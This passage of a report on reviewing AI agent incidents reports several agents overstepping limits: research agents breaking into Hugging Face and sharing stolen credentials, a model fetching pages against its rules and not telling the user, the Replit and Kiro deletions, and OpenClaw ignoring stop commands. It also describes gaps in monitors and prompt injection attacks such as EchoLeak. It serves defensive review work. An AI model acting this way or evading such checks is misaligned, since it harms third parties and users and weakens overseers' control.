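Auto mode and the reasoning monitor failed on different incidents, so together they would have been more useful than either alone. But three incidents are far too few to estimate how often their misses overlap. The reasoning monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation, and a second monitor reading the same reasoning might well accept it too. The cyber classifiers still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each run when Anthropic showed them only the model's actions.

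### Whether production safeguards would have stopped the intrusion

After an incident in a test environment, a company may say that the safeguards in its products would have prevented it. Anthropic said in July that its own would have blocked the behaviour it found. OpenAI makes a slightly weaker claim about the Hugging Face incident, that its production guardrails would have detected it as unsafe. The full argument goes like this:

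1. OpenAI's products have safeguards that the ExploitGym agents lacked. These are the cyber classifiers, a scaffold and system prompt that steer agents away from harm, and auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run.
2. In tests after the incident, these safeguards worked against the behaviour that led to the intrusion.
3. Safeguards that work in such tests would also have worked during the incident.
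4. Therefore, production safeguards would have stopped the intrusion.

The first premise is mostly right, but the products don't all have the same protection. Auto-review is a mode that OpenAI recommends to customers of Codex, its coding agent, so some may not use it. It also reviews only actions that need elevated permissions. The agents built their first message board with credentials OpenAI had given them, so auto-review might not have examined the messages on it.

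The evidence for the second premise varies by safeguard. OpenAI says its classifiers would have flagged the models' work on high-risk ExploitGym tasks as unsafe. Those tasks require working attacks, so flagging them doesn't show that the classifiers can distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on Hugging Face. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, on the instructions for the exercise. They would have prevented the incidents by stopping those evaluations before they began, but they would also have stopped the thousands of evaluations in which nothing went wrong.

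The production scaffold and system prompt did better and could make compromises of outside systems more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI attributes this reduction to the ChatGPT scaffold in one part of its report and to the Codex scaffold in another, and it gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs.

Without those figures, we can't tell how many agents would still have misbehaved. Suppose 30% of runs compromised outside systems in the research setup. A hundredfold reduction leaves 0.3%, or 30 runs in every 10,000, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Thirty agents would have had far less help from one another than the roughly 700 that joined the attack, so the intrusion might have failed. But one agent that got in and shared a working password could still have done serious damage.

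OpenAI also ran auto-review on some recorded runs from the incident. It reports that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run, but gives no exact share or false-alarm rate. The recordings also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. If auto-review caught 90% of dangerous actions and each attempt were independent, an agent that made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Pausing the agent after three consecutive refusals would lower that chance to 27%. Anthropic's auto mode similarly prompts the user for a decision after three consecutive refusals, but this depends on someone being there to answer.

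The third premise is the hardest to defend. OpenAI chose and ran these tests after the incident, when it knew what the agents had done, and it describes the results for the scaffold and auto-review as preliminary. Anthropic made a similar claim in July that weakened when the company tested it. The cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, but auto mode would have blocked only two.

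The safeguards would therefore probably have made the intrusion less likely, but the evidence doesn't show that they would have stopped it. Even if they would have, that is mainly reassuring about OpenAI's products. The intrusion came from research systems, where OpenAI says models often run without production safeguards, and the model behind most of it was never meant for release. Production safeguards don't protect third parties from a model that the company is still testing without them.

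OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the cyber classifiers, since leaving them on would have defeated the purpose of the test. It's less clear that it needed to switch off the other safeguards. A reviewer can block attacks on everything except the assigned target and still let a model show how well it can attack that target. Anthropic now uses a similar classifier in its internal evaluations. It looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

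Such a guardrail could still lower scores if it interrupted legitimate work. A company can measure this by running the same solvable tasks in a sealed environment with the guardrail on and off. If the scores are about the same, the company doesn't need to leave the guardrail off to measure capability.

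## What the agent was permitted to do and what it needed

Reviewers compare what the agent could do with what its task required, because removing a permission the agent doesn't need is usually more dependable than relying on a guardrail. A guardrail has to catch a harmful action every time the agent attempts it.

### Four sets of permissions

Reviewers can sort an agent's permissions into four sets, which overlap:

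- the permissions granted, meaning everything its credentials, tools and network access let it do directly
- the permissions it used in the incident
- the permissions its task needed
- whatever it could reach indirectly, by causing another system to act

For the online shop's refund agent, the comparison might look like this. (The details are invented.)

| Permission | Access | Used in the incident | Needed for refunds |
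|---|---|---|---|
| Look up customers | Granted | Yes | Yes |
| Reply to customers in chat | Granted | Yes | Yes |
| Refund a customer who has an open complaint | Granted | No | Yes |
| Pay a customer who has none | Granted | Yes | No |
| Save notes for later runs | Granted | Yes | No |
| Edit customer records | Granted | No | No |
| Delete customer records | Granted | No | No |
| See staff wages in the payment account | Granted | No | No |
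| Order stock, through an agent that reads the refund records | Indirect | Yes | No |
| Email customers, through a service that writes to anyone whose record changes | Indirect | No | No |
| Read customers' orders | None | No | Yes |

The shop granted eight permissions, and the task needed three of them, so the direct excess is five. The two indirect permissions bring the total excess to seven. Only three of those seven contributed to the incident. If the shop removed just those three, its agent could still delete every customer record.

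The last row shows the opposite mistake, where the agent needed to read orders but couldn't. In the shop's experiment, adding order numbers to the search results cut wrong choices from 62% to 3%, so this missing permission did more damage than most of the excess ones. Reviewers would miss it if they looked only for permissions to remove.

A count also gives permission to delete all the records the same weight as permission to see the wages, so the shop should deal with the most harmful permissions first.

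One payment tool covers both the third and fourth rows of this table, so a list of the agent's tools wouldn't have separated them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a company can restrict an agent: which tools it sees, whether the current step requires the tool, the details of the call (such as the recipient and amount), how much data comes back, and how much authority it can hand to a sub-agent. The shop needs to restrict the details of the call so that the tool pays only the person who complained.

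Indirect permissions are easy to miss when a company reviews its agents one at a time. Suppose the refund agent can change a customer's address and a separate shipping agent can send goods to whatever address is on file. Neither agent can send a kettle to a stranger on its own, but together they can. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations across all of a company's agents at the design stage.

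### Package access that became a path to the internet

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' tasks sometimes required software packages. OpenAI didn't let the agents download these from the internet, but gave them access to an internal package server that could fetch packages for them. By design, many research workloads used the same credential for this server.

That credential allowed more than the task needed. OpenAI calls it a "reader" credential in its table of events, but it also let agents leave messages on the server. So reviewers should test what a credential allows instead of relying on its name.

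Sharing the credential caused two further problems. A server can't use a shared credential to identify which agent is acting. Staff also can't revoke the credential for one agent without cutting off all the others that use it.

The indirect permission was more serious, because the package server had the internet access that the agents lacked. In early July OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads, but agents could still reach the server, and the server could still reach the internet. OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access, where "transitive" means through another system.

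Some narrow permissions did limit what an agent could reach. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained temporary credentials belonging to a single production machine at Hugging Face. It could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Those refusals are better evidence that narrow credentials work than a policy document would be. An agent running on the research model instead found a secret for Hugging Face's access-management tool, which gave it an administrator's view of a whole cluster.

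OpenAI could have copied a fixed set of packages into an offline store, but an agent that needed any other package would have failed its task. OpenAI describes its original design as a balance between security and usefulness, and any company that narrows an agent's permissions has to make a similar choice.

### Why the minimal set is hard to find

Engineers can read an ordinary program's code to see which files and services it uses, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs. The shop's agent may need only the customer's name and order for one ticket, but have to check a delivery date, read an old complaint or convert a foreign currency for another. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that the authority a task requires can also change during a run, as the agent discovers new subgoals.

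An obvious method is to watch the agent for a while and remove whatever it doesn't use. Suppose it needs a certain permission in 1% of runs, and the company watches 100 independent runs. The chance that none of them uses the permission is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

So more than a third of the time, the company would remove a permission that legitimate work requires.

Most agents will have several such permissions. If an agent has ten, each needed independently in 1% of runs, a sample of 100 runs would miss 3.7 of them on average and have only about a 1% chance of including all ten. Removing the missed permissions would break roughly 3.6% of later runs. If the shop handles 1,000 tickets a month, that would affect about 36 customers, and the cause might be hard to spot because their tickets would be unusual in different ways. The shop would need to watch 525 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing all ten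 permissions in use.

A minimal set of permissions based on watching the agent can also be too large, because agents use permissions they don't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study of 544 scenarios in which agents could choose between more and less privileged tools. Six of the 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. At OpenAI, a usage log from June would have recorded agents regularly writing to the package server, so a minimal set based on that log would have included write access.

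A better method is to take a permission away and see whether the agent still succeeds. *PRISM* (2026) defines how necessary a tool is by the change in the probability of success when the tool is hidden from the agent. For a tool *t*, one way to write this is

need(*t*) = Pr[success | all tools] − Pr[success | all tools except *t*].

This is the same kind of test that reviewers use to find the cause of a failure, and testing one tool at a time has the same weakness. Suppose the shop's agent can find an order with either of two search tools. It succeeds 95% of the time with both, 94% with only one and 20% with neither. Removing either tool alone makes little difference, so each appears almost useless and the shop might remove both. To avoid this, reviewers would have to test combinations of tools, and 20 tools have more than a million combinations. *PRISM* tests a selection of them and trains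 a model on the results to estimate how well the agent would do with the rest.

The test's result also depends on what counts as success. The OpenAI agent that changed the time on a social media post could do so only with administrator rights. Hiding those rights would have reduced its success rate, so the test would classify them as necessary. Reviewers should count a run as successful only if the agent completed the task in a way it was allowed to.

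### Methods for keeping permissions small

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has access to every tool, whether or not the current task requires it. This is convenient because nobody has to decide what the agent can access while it is working. But *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that the agent can then call any tool at any time, even when an attacker may be controlling it.

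Recent methods narrow permissions as the agent works. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes two such systems. AgenTRIM first works out what each tool actually does, then filters the tools at every step. PAuth derives a set of permissions from the wording of the user's request. This helps when the request is clear, but a vague one such as "sort out this customer's problem" could justify almost any permission, and an attacker who can alter the request may gain wider permissions. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) focuses on the most dangerous tools, which stay hidden until the task depends on them and the agent has authority to use them.

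The field has no agreed way to compare these methods. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure how many attacks a method prevents, and also its false denials (refusals of something the agent legitimately needed), the burden on users and the delays it causes.

Even rare false denials can disrupt many runs. If a method wrongly refuses 1% of calls and a task takes 30 calls, 26% of runs will include at least one wrong refusal. Some agents will find another way to finish, so the success rate may fall by less than that. But an agent that looks for a way around a refusal is also a risk, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

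Benchmarks may also miss these drawbacks. AgenTRIM's evaluation used adversarial tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. If one task in a hundred needs a particular permission, there is a 38% chance that none of 97 randomly chosen tasks would need it. A method could therefore complete every ordinary task in the benchmark and still block rare legitimate work at a real company.

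A company can restrict an agent's permissions with less disruption if it treats those the agent rarely needs differently from those it never needs. The shop's agent might need to refund a customer in a foreign currency once in a hundred tickets. The shop could withhold that permission by default and grant it for a single ticket when the agent requests it, as long as a person or another system checks the request. The customer would wait longer but still get the refund.

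### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry, was building an app with Replit's agent. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr's own account lists five problems. The biggest was that the agent had direct access to live data while it was still developing the app. Lemkin's team had assumed that the development and live databases were separate, but there was only one.

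The agent needed to create and delete test data. It never needed to delete live data, and during the code freeze it didn't need to change anything. Because test and live data shared a database, any credential that let the agent do its ordinary work also let it delete live records. The freeze changed only the agent's instructions, not its permissions. Lemkin says he repeated those instructions eleven times in capital letters.

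The agent also needed Replit's internal documentation on backups but had no access to it, which may help explain why it wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover his data. Replit has since given the agent access.

Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of the development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. The Stack quotes him as saying that the separation would prevent such a deletion "categorically".

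The agent no longer seems to have that direct permission. According to Replit's current documentation, it can't modify the production database and normally reads it through a read-only copy. But it could still cause data loss indirectly. If the agent deletes a column from the development database, publishing the app can delete the same column from the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and applies them only after the user approves. The agent also writes the app's code, and the published app can change live data, so a bug in that code could delete data later.

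Under an older Replit system, copying an app left the original and the copy, including their published versions, connected to the same database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion.

### Comparing the remedies

Separating test from production would have prevented the Replit deletion, whatever the agent decided to do. It is a good first remedy for coding agents, since most of their work belongs in the test environment. It doesn't help an agent whose job is to act on live systems, such as the shop's agent, which can't refund real customers from a test account. Separation also fails if the environments share a service, as OpenAI's sandboxes and other internal systems shared a package server.

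Read-only access by default does little to limit agents that mainly answer questions or investigate faults. Reading can still do harm, because an agent that reads a password may be able to use it elsewhere. A service meant for reading may also let agents make changes. On 26 May, agents created a repository on Hugging Face through OpenAI's service for controlled web access, using access tokens that other people had left exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion.

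A task-scoped credential works only for a single task. If the shop issued a new one for each ticket, valid for one payment to the customer who opened that ticket, the agent could no longer pay the stranger who shared her name. This is probably the best remedy for the shop, but someone has to write code that links each ticket to the right customer. If that code also matches people by name, the credential will authorise a payment to the wrong person again.

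Short-lived credentials limit how long anyone can use a stolen copy. Agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after obtaining them. If the credentials had expired after 15 minutes, they would have been useless to other agents. The first agent could still have obtained new ones in the same way, so short lifetimes work best alongside a fix for the original leak.

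Giving each agent its own identity lets staff see which agent did something and revoke one agent's access without stopping the rest. It doesn't reduce what an agent can do, but it makes the other remedies easier to apply, because a company can't give two agents different permissions if they share a credential.

If the agent's actions are reversible, nobody has to predict what it will need. The agent can have broad permission to delete data if the system keeps deleted data for a while. Replit, for example, can restore a production database within seven days of its removal. Reversibility does little for confidentiality, since nobody can undo a leak, and a payment may be impossible to recover. Staff also have to notice the damage in time. The shop took nine days to notice its wrong refunds, which would have been too late for a seven-day recovery period. The agent must also not have permission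 to delete the backups.

A company that can't yet work out the minimal set of permissions an agent needs should start with separation and reversibility, because neither requires knowing that set exactly. It can then narrow the remaining permissions as it learns which ones the work requires.

### "A permissions error, not an AI error"

In December 2025, a disruption affected Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the disruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Standard's summary of that report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

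Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

Amazon's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A misconfigured role allowed a change that it should not have allowed.
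2. With the right permissions, the disruption wouldn't have happened.
3. The same thing could have happened with any other developer tool, or with a person making the change by hand.
4. Therefore the cause was the permissions and not the AI.

The first two premises are plausible, and the critics mostly accept them. The Decoder reports that the AI tools had operator-level permissions and that nobody had to review their changes. LeadDev concludes that "human error" is probably technically right, but adds that engineers increasingly supervise such work instead of doing it themselves, which makes it harder to separate human responsibility from machine responsibility.

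The third premise is true but doesn't support the conclusion, because it shows only that an engineer could have deleted the environment, not that an engineer was as likely to do so as Kiro. As an invented example, suppose that with the misconfigured role, Kiro would delete a live environment in 20 of every 10,000 repairs and an engineer in 1, while with the correct role neither could. The role is then a cause because correcting it would prevent every deletion, and the choice of Kiro is also a cause because it made a deletion 20 times as likely under the misconfigured role.

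If Kiro's rate were also 1 in 10,000, Amazon would have a much better case. Amazon could find out by rebuilding the environment in isolation and giving the same problem to Kiro many times and to a number of engineers with the same permissions. Outsiders don't have these figures. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it. This gap is common. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of agent-related events but left tool privilege out of its analysis because too few of the sources covered it.

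In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), the cloud economist Corey Quinn accuses Amazon of blaming its engineers to protect the reputation of its AI tools. His evidence is largely about Amazon's public relations, so it doesn't establish what caused the disruption. But "user error" is a poor finding in a blameless review because it doesn't explain why the role was too broad or why letting Kiro work alone seemed safe. The second question is more pressing if the outages were "entirely foreseeable", as an unnamed source told the Financial Times.

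The two accounts imply different fixes. If Amazon is right, it should correct the role, look for similar mistakes elsewhere and check who has access to production. It has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access, but its wording doesn't make clear whether a colleague approves the access once or reviews every change an agent then makes. Quinn takes it to mean reviews of AI-generated changes, and objects that Amazon has been laying off the staff needed to do them. If he has read it correctly, Amazon would need to budget for the reviewers' time.

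If the critics are right, Amazon should also change how it uses the agent. It could give Kiro a narrower role than the engineers who use it, test how often it rebuilds something it could have repaired, and train it to prefer the smaller change. A reviewer who accepted the finding "not AI" would have no reason to propose these changes. A reviewer who wrote only "AI error" could leave the misconfigured role in place for the next engineer or tool.

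Amazon used similar wording in March 2026, after a series of incidents affecting its shopping site. It said that only one had involved AI, that the cause was "unrelated to AI", and that its systems had let a user error have too broad an impact. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that, according to CNBC, the reference was later deleted. Quinn writes that in the one incident involving AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had based on outdated internal documentation. A narrower permission might have limited the damage, but Amazon would also have needed to correct the documentation.

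## Whether the agent's context could be trusted

An agent that has only the permissions it needs can still use them badly if the text it reads is wrong. Context integrity means that this text meets four conditions at the moment the agent acts:

- It is complete, so the model has every instruction and fact that the step depends on.
- It is current, so the facts in it still hold.
- Its origin is known, so someone can tell who wrote each passage.
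- It contains no unauthorised instructions, meaning orders from people with no right to direct the agent.

A false statement from an authorised source can seem to meet all four conditions. For example, the people running an Anthropic evaluation wrongly told Claude models in the prompts that the models had no internet access. Reviewers should therefore apply the second condition strictly and compare each factual claim with the real state of the system at the time.

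### Bad input or bad reasoning

A failure of context integrity is a problem with the agent's input, which makes it different from an error by the model. Given its note about search results, the shop's agent acted sensibly when it paid the first customer listed, and a more capable model might have done the same.

An agent can also have correct instructions in its context and fail because of its own reasoning. Anthropic describes a near-final version of Claude Opus 5 whose system prompt prohibited fetching web pages with command-line tools. In its written reasoning, the model called the rule unambiguous, then argued that it couldn't apply because it would leave too many questions unanswerable. The model fetched the page and didn't tell the user.

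Prompt injection usually involves both faults, because someone puts a hostile instruction in the context and the model then follows it. Reviewers should record both, since a company can keep such text away from the model and also choose a model that is better at ignoring it.

### How context goes wrong

A model reads its instructions and its data as one continuous text. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read as data, such as an email, a web page or a code comment, and the model treats it as an order. Developers train models to give some sources priority over others, but that priority is a learned tendency, not an enforced control.

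Long-term memory can carry one bad passage into many runs, so an attacker needs to get a false note saved only once. By the time the note causes harm, the email that planted it may no longer be in the context, and the note looks like the agent's own work. The shop's note did similar damage without an attacker. Reviewers should trace a suspect note to the run that wrote it and examine that run's context as well.

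Instructions can also disappear during a long run. When the context is nearly full, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. The user's instructions are often among the oldest text, and the summary can keep the facts of the work but drop a condition on how to do it.

Retrieval can fail by returning outdated information or nothing. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer support agent that looks up each person's order history. The lookup service limits how many requests it accepts, so the agent sometimes can't see the history and gives generic advice instead. If a tool returns the same blank result when a lookup fails as when there is nothing to find, the model can't distinguish the two cases.

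The model learns what its tools do mostly from short descriptions that the scaffold gives it. Ezell and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking tool's description can contain instructions to send private data to an attacker. An honest description can also mislead. If the description of the shop's search tool included "best match first", for instance, the agent had a good reason to pay the first Moreno.

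Messages from other agents are also inputs, and they can be false, outdated or hostile like any other text.

### Rebuilding what the model read

Reviewers first use the saved records to reconstruct the exact text the model received at the decisive step. The chat window usually leaves out tool descriptions, retrieved documents and the summaries that replaced older text, so a copy of it isn't enough. Reviewers also need the raw text of emails and web pages, since an attacker may have made an instruction invisible to people.

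Next, they label each passage with its source and its authority, which means whether it may give the agent orders or only supply facts. Suppose a customer asks the shop to refund a faulty toaster and attaches a receipt. The agent pays at once, and the toaster never comes back. (The case is invented.)

| Passage | Author | Authority | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop | Can give orders | Sound |
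| Refund policy | The shop | Can give orders | Has no rule about waiting for the returned item |
| Payment tool's description | The payment company | Facts only | Sound |
| Customer's message | The customer | Can request a refund but not change the rules | Sound |
| Receipt | The customer | Facts only | Contains hidden text telling the agent to pay immediately |

Reviewers then look for the earliest passage that was wrongly included or left out, because later faults may follow from it. Missing passages are harder to find because nothing in the text marks the gap. The best way to find them is to compare the context with a list of what the agent should have had, such as the user's full instructions and the latest policy. In this case the missing rule is the earliest fault, and a reviewer who went straight to the hidden text might not notice it.

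The last step is to resample the decision with the hostile passage removed or the missing one restored, and see how often the agent does the same thing. Reviewers should remove only the hidden text from the receipt, because an agent with no receipt might refuse the refund for that reason alone.

### EchoLeak

The 2025 EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows that hostile text in an agent's context can expose confidential data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is a first-hand account from Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw. Before answering an employee's question, Copilot retrieves relevant material from the company's mail, files and chats. That material could include an attacker's email with instructions to leak the confidential documents retrieved alongside it.

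Ravia calls this a scope violation, because text from outside the organisation directed the model to use data from inside it. Willison (2025) says more generally that the danger comes from combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would have prevented the theft.

The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. However, Kumar and colleagues point out that Copilot retrieved the email only when a user asked it something. An ordinary question could therefore trigger the attack well after the email arrived, and a review that looked only at messages from the day of the question could miss the email.

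Copilot's own list of sources wouldn't have been reliable either, because Aim Labs found that the email could make Copilot leave it out of the references. A reviewer would need the retrieval system's record of what it passed to the model.

That record may belong to another company. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shadowleak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that succeeded every time in controlled tests. The stolen data was sent from the provider's servers, so the customer's browser and security logs could show nothing unusual.

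Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so Kumar and colleagues class EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability rather than a case of harm.

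If someone had used a malicious email to make Copilot leak company secrets, reviewers could easily have tested the cause by removing the email and rerunning the agent. Nothing else would have prompted Copilot to send the secrets to a stranger, so the leak should have stopped in nearly every run.

### The OpenClaw email deletion

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was sorting her email with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. According to her account, which Willison (2026) quotes, she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don’t action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

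The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. If so, there was no attacker and perhaps nothing false in the context, only a missing instruction, so searching the transcript for suspicious text would have turned up nothing.

Her explanation is plausible, but no independent evidence for it is public. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that nobody has published the session logs, the full transcript or a review by OpenClaw's developers. There are at least three other possibilities:

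- Another instruction may have encouraged the agent to act. Yue had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in its files, but said she might have missed something.
- The agent may have gone back to what it did with the test inbox, a possibility raised in Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026).
- The summary may have kept her instruction and the model may have ignored it, which would be a model error.

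With the logs, reviewers could read the summary that replaced the start of the run. If Yue's instruction was missing, they could restore it and resample the first deletion. A large drop in deletions would support her explanation that compaction removed the instruction. If the instruction was there all along, reviewers would consider the other explanations.

Yue also sent three messages in three minutes telling the agent to stop, but it carried on. Reviewers would need to find out whether the scaffold passed those messages to the model. If the scaffold held them until the current job finished, the model could not have acted on them in time.

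The agent later admitted breaking her instruction and apologised, but only after she had confronted it, so the admission is weak evidence of what was in its context while it was deleting. It also told her that it had saved a rule to its memory requiring approval before it acts. The rule would survive another compaction only if the scaffold reloads the memory afterwards or exempts it from summarisation.

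Failures without an attacker deserve as much attention as attacks. Kumar and colleagues collected public records that include 92 safety failures no adversary had triggered, and 87 of those caused real harm. The records also include 199 responsibly disclosed flaws, of which only 2 caused real harm. Because the records cover only what people make public, they don't establish which kind of failure is more common. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a test of prompt injection, involve an attacker, so an agent could pass every one and still lose an instruction, as Yue's may have.

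### How often prompt injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI held. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

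Those rates include attempts that participants used to try out ideas. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks that participants submitted for judging.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas real attackers usually know much less. However, a better attacker can do more with the same information. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of scenarios in a copy of the competition, while people had succeeded on only a small share of them. The 84% counts scenarios rather than attempts, so it isn't comparable with the competition's success rates, but it suggests that those rates aren't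 a true upper bound.

Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on that model worked 4.7% of the time in another Gray Swan test, about nine times the model's rate in the competition. Ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time and 100 attempts 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so extrapolating from a single-attempt rate can exaggerate the risk.

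Newer models resist prompt injection better, but their ranking depends on the test. This table compares four Claude models on a Gray Swan benchmark and on Anthropic's own test of agents that use a web browser. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the Gray Swan figures from Anthropic.

| Model | Gray Swan, success within 15 attempts | Browser test, without safeguards |
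|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 is the weakest of the four on one test and the strongest on the other, so a company should look for results from agents that do work similar to its own. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%.

No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's extra safeguards switched on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a strong result, but if we treat the scenarios as a random sample, the true success rate for attacks could still be as high as about 2.3%. The result also doesn't apply to a company that uses the model without those safeguards.

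Attacks also change. Gray Swan has held further rounds of its competition through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and the organisers planned new scenarios for each. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a larger collection of attacks may be one attack repeated, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

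### When the agent might have done it anyway

None of these rates can show whether an injection caused a particular incident. In the toaster case, suppose the reviewers delete the hidden text from the receipt, resample 200 times, and find that the agent still pays immediately in 100 runs. The shop might conclude that the text made no difference, since the agent would have paid about half the time anyway.

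That conclusion is premature, because the reviewers also need the rate with the text in place. If that rate is also 50%, they have no evidence that the attack worked. If it is 90%, the text raised the rate by 40 percentage points and was a contributing factor. A couple of dozen runs under each condition would usually be enough to detect a difference that large, but distinguishing 55% from 50% would take roughly 1,600 runs per condition.

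Even at 90%, the reviewers can't be sure that the text made the difference to this particular payment. By the same calculation as for the shop's note, the text was necessary in at least 40 of every 90 immediate payments, or 44%. It was necessary in at most 50 of the 90, or 56%, because it can have made the difference only in the 50 runs out of 100 that would otherwise have gone well. The chance that it made the difference to this refund is therefore close to even.

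The agent's written reasoning may help show whether the hidden text caused the payment, mainly if the agent cites the text there as its reason for paying. Reasoning that doesn't mention the text would be much weaker evidence that the text had no effect.

If a reviewer recorded only "prompt injection" as the cause, the shop could filter out all the hidden text and its agent would still pay too early half the time. The clean runs point to a gap in the refund policy, so the reviewers should add the missing rule and resample with the hidden text still there. If the rate of early payments falls from 90% to 5%, the new rule does far more good than a perfect filter, which would only lower the rate to 50%.

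Reviewers should also describe the action as precisely as the record allows before they count how often it occurs. If the hidden text had named a bank account and the agent had paid into it, "paid immediately" would be too broad a description. The agent might pay immediately in half of all runs without the hidden text, but it would almost never choose an account number that appeared only in that text.

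## Where a person could have stopped the agent

A person may be able to stop an agent that is acting on a false note or a hostile email before it does harm. Reviewers therefore look for the oversight gates in an incident, the points where someone could or should have approved, stopped or escalated the agent's actions.

### Four kinds of gate

The online shop could put a person in charge of its refund agent in four ways:

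- Approval before an action: the agent proposes a refund and waits until an employee agrees.
- Live supervision with a stop control: the agent pays refunds while an employee watches and can halt it.
- Escalation after an alert: a monitor or a customer reports something odd, and an employee decides whether to stop the agent.
- Authorisation to resume: the agent is off after a failure, and a manager decides whether it may start again and on what conditions.

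An approver can take their time over each request because the agent waits for an answer, but they may have hundreds to review. A supervisor has to notice trouble as it happens, which is hard during long jobs. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, but by January the longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes.

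Someone answering an alert has to work out from the logs what the agent has been doing, often while it is still acting. The person who authorises a restart usually has the most time and information, so a bad decision about a restart is the hardest to blame on time pressure.

### Gates that exist only on paper

A gate works only if the person responsible for it has the information to recognise a problem, enough time to act, the authority to say no and a working control. Summer Yue had everything but the working control when OpenClaw was deleting her email. She could see and understand what was happening, and the inbox was hers, but the agent carried on after she told it to stop.

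To find out whether a gate was real, reviewers can ask five questions:

1. What did the person see? Reviewers need the exact screen or message. An employee who sees only "Refund Moreno, $60" can't tell that it's the wrong Moreno.
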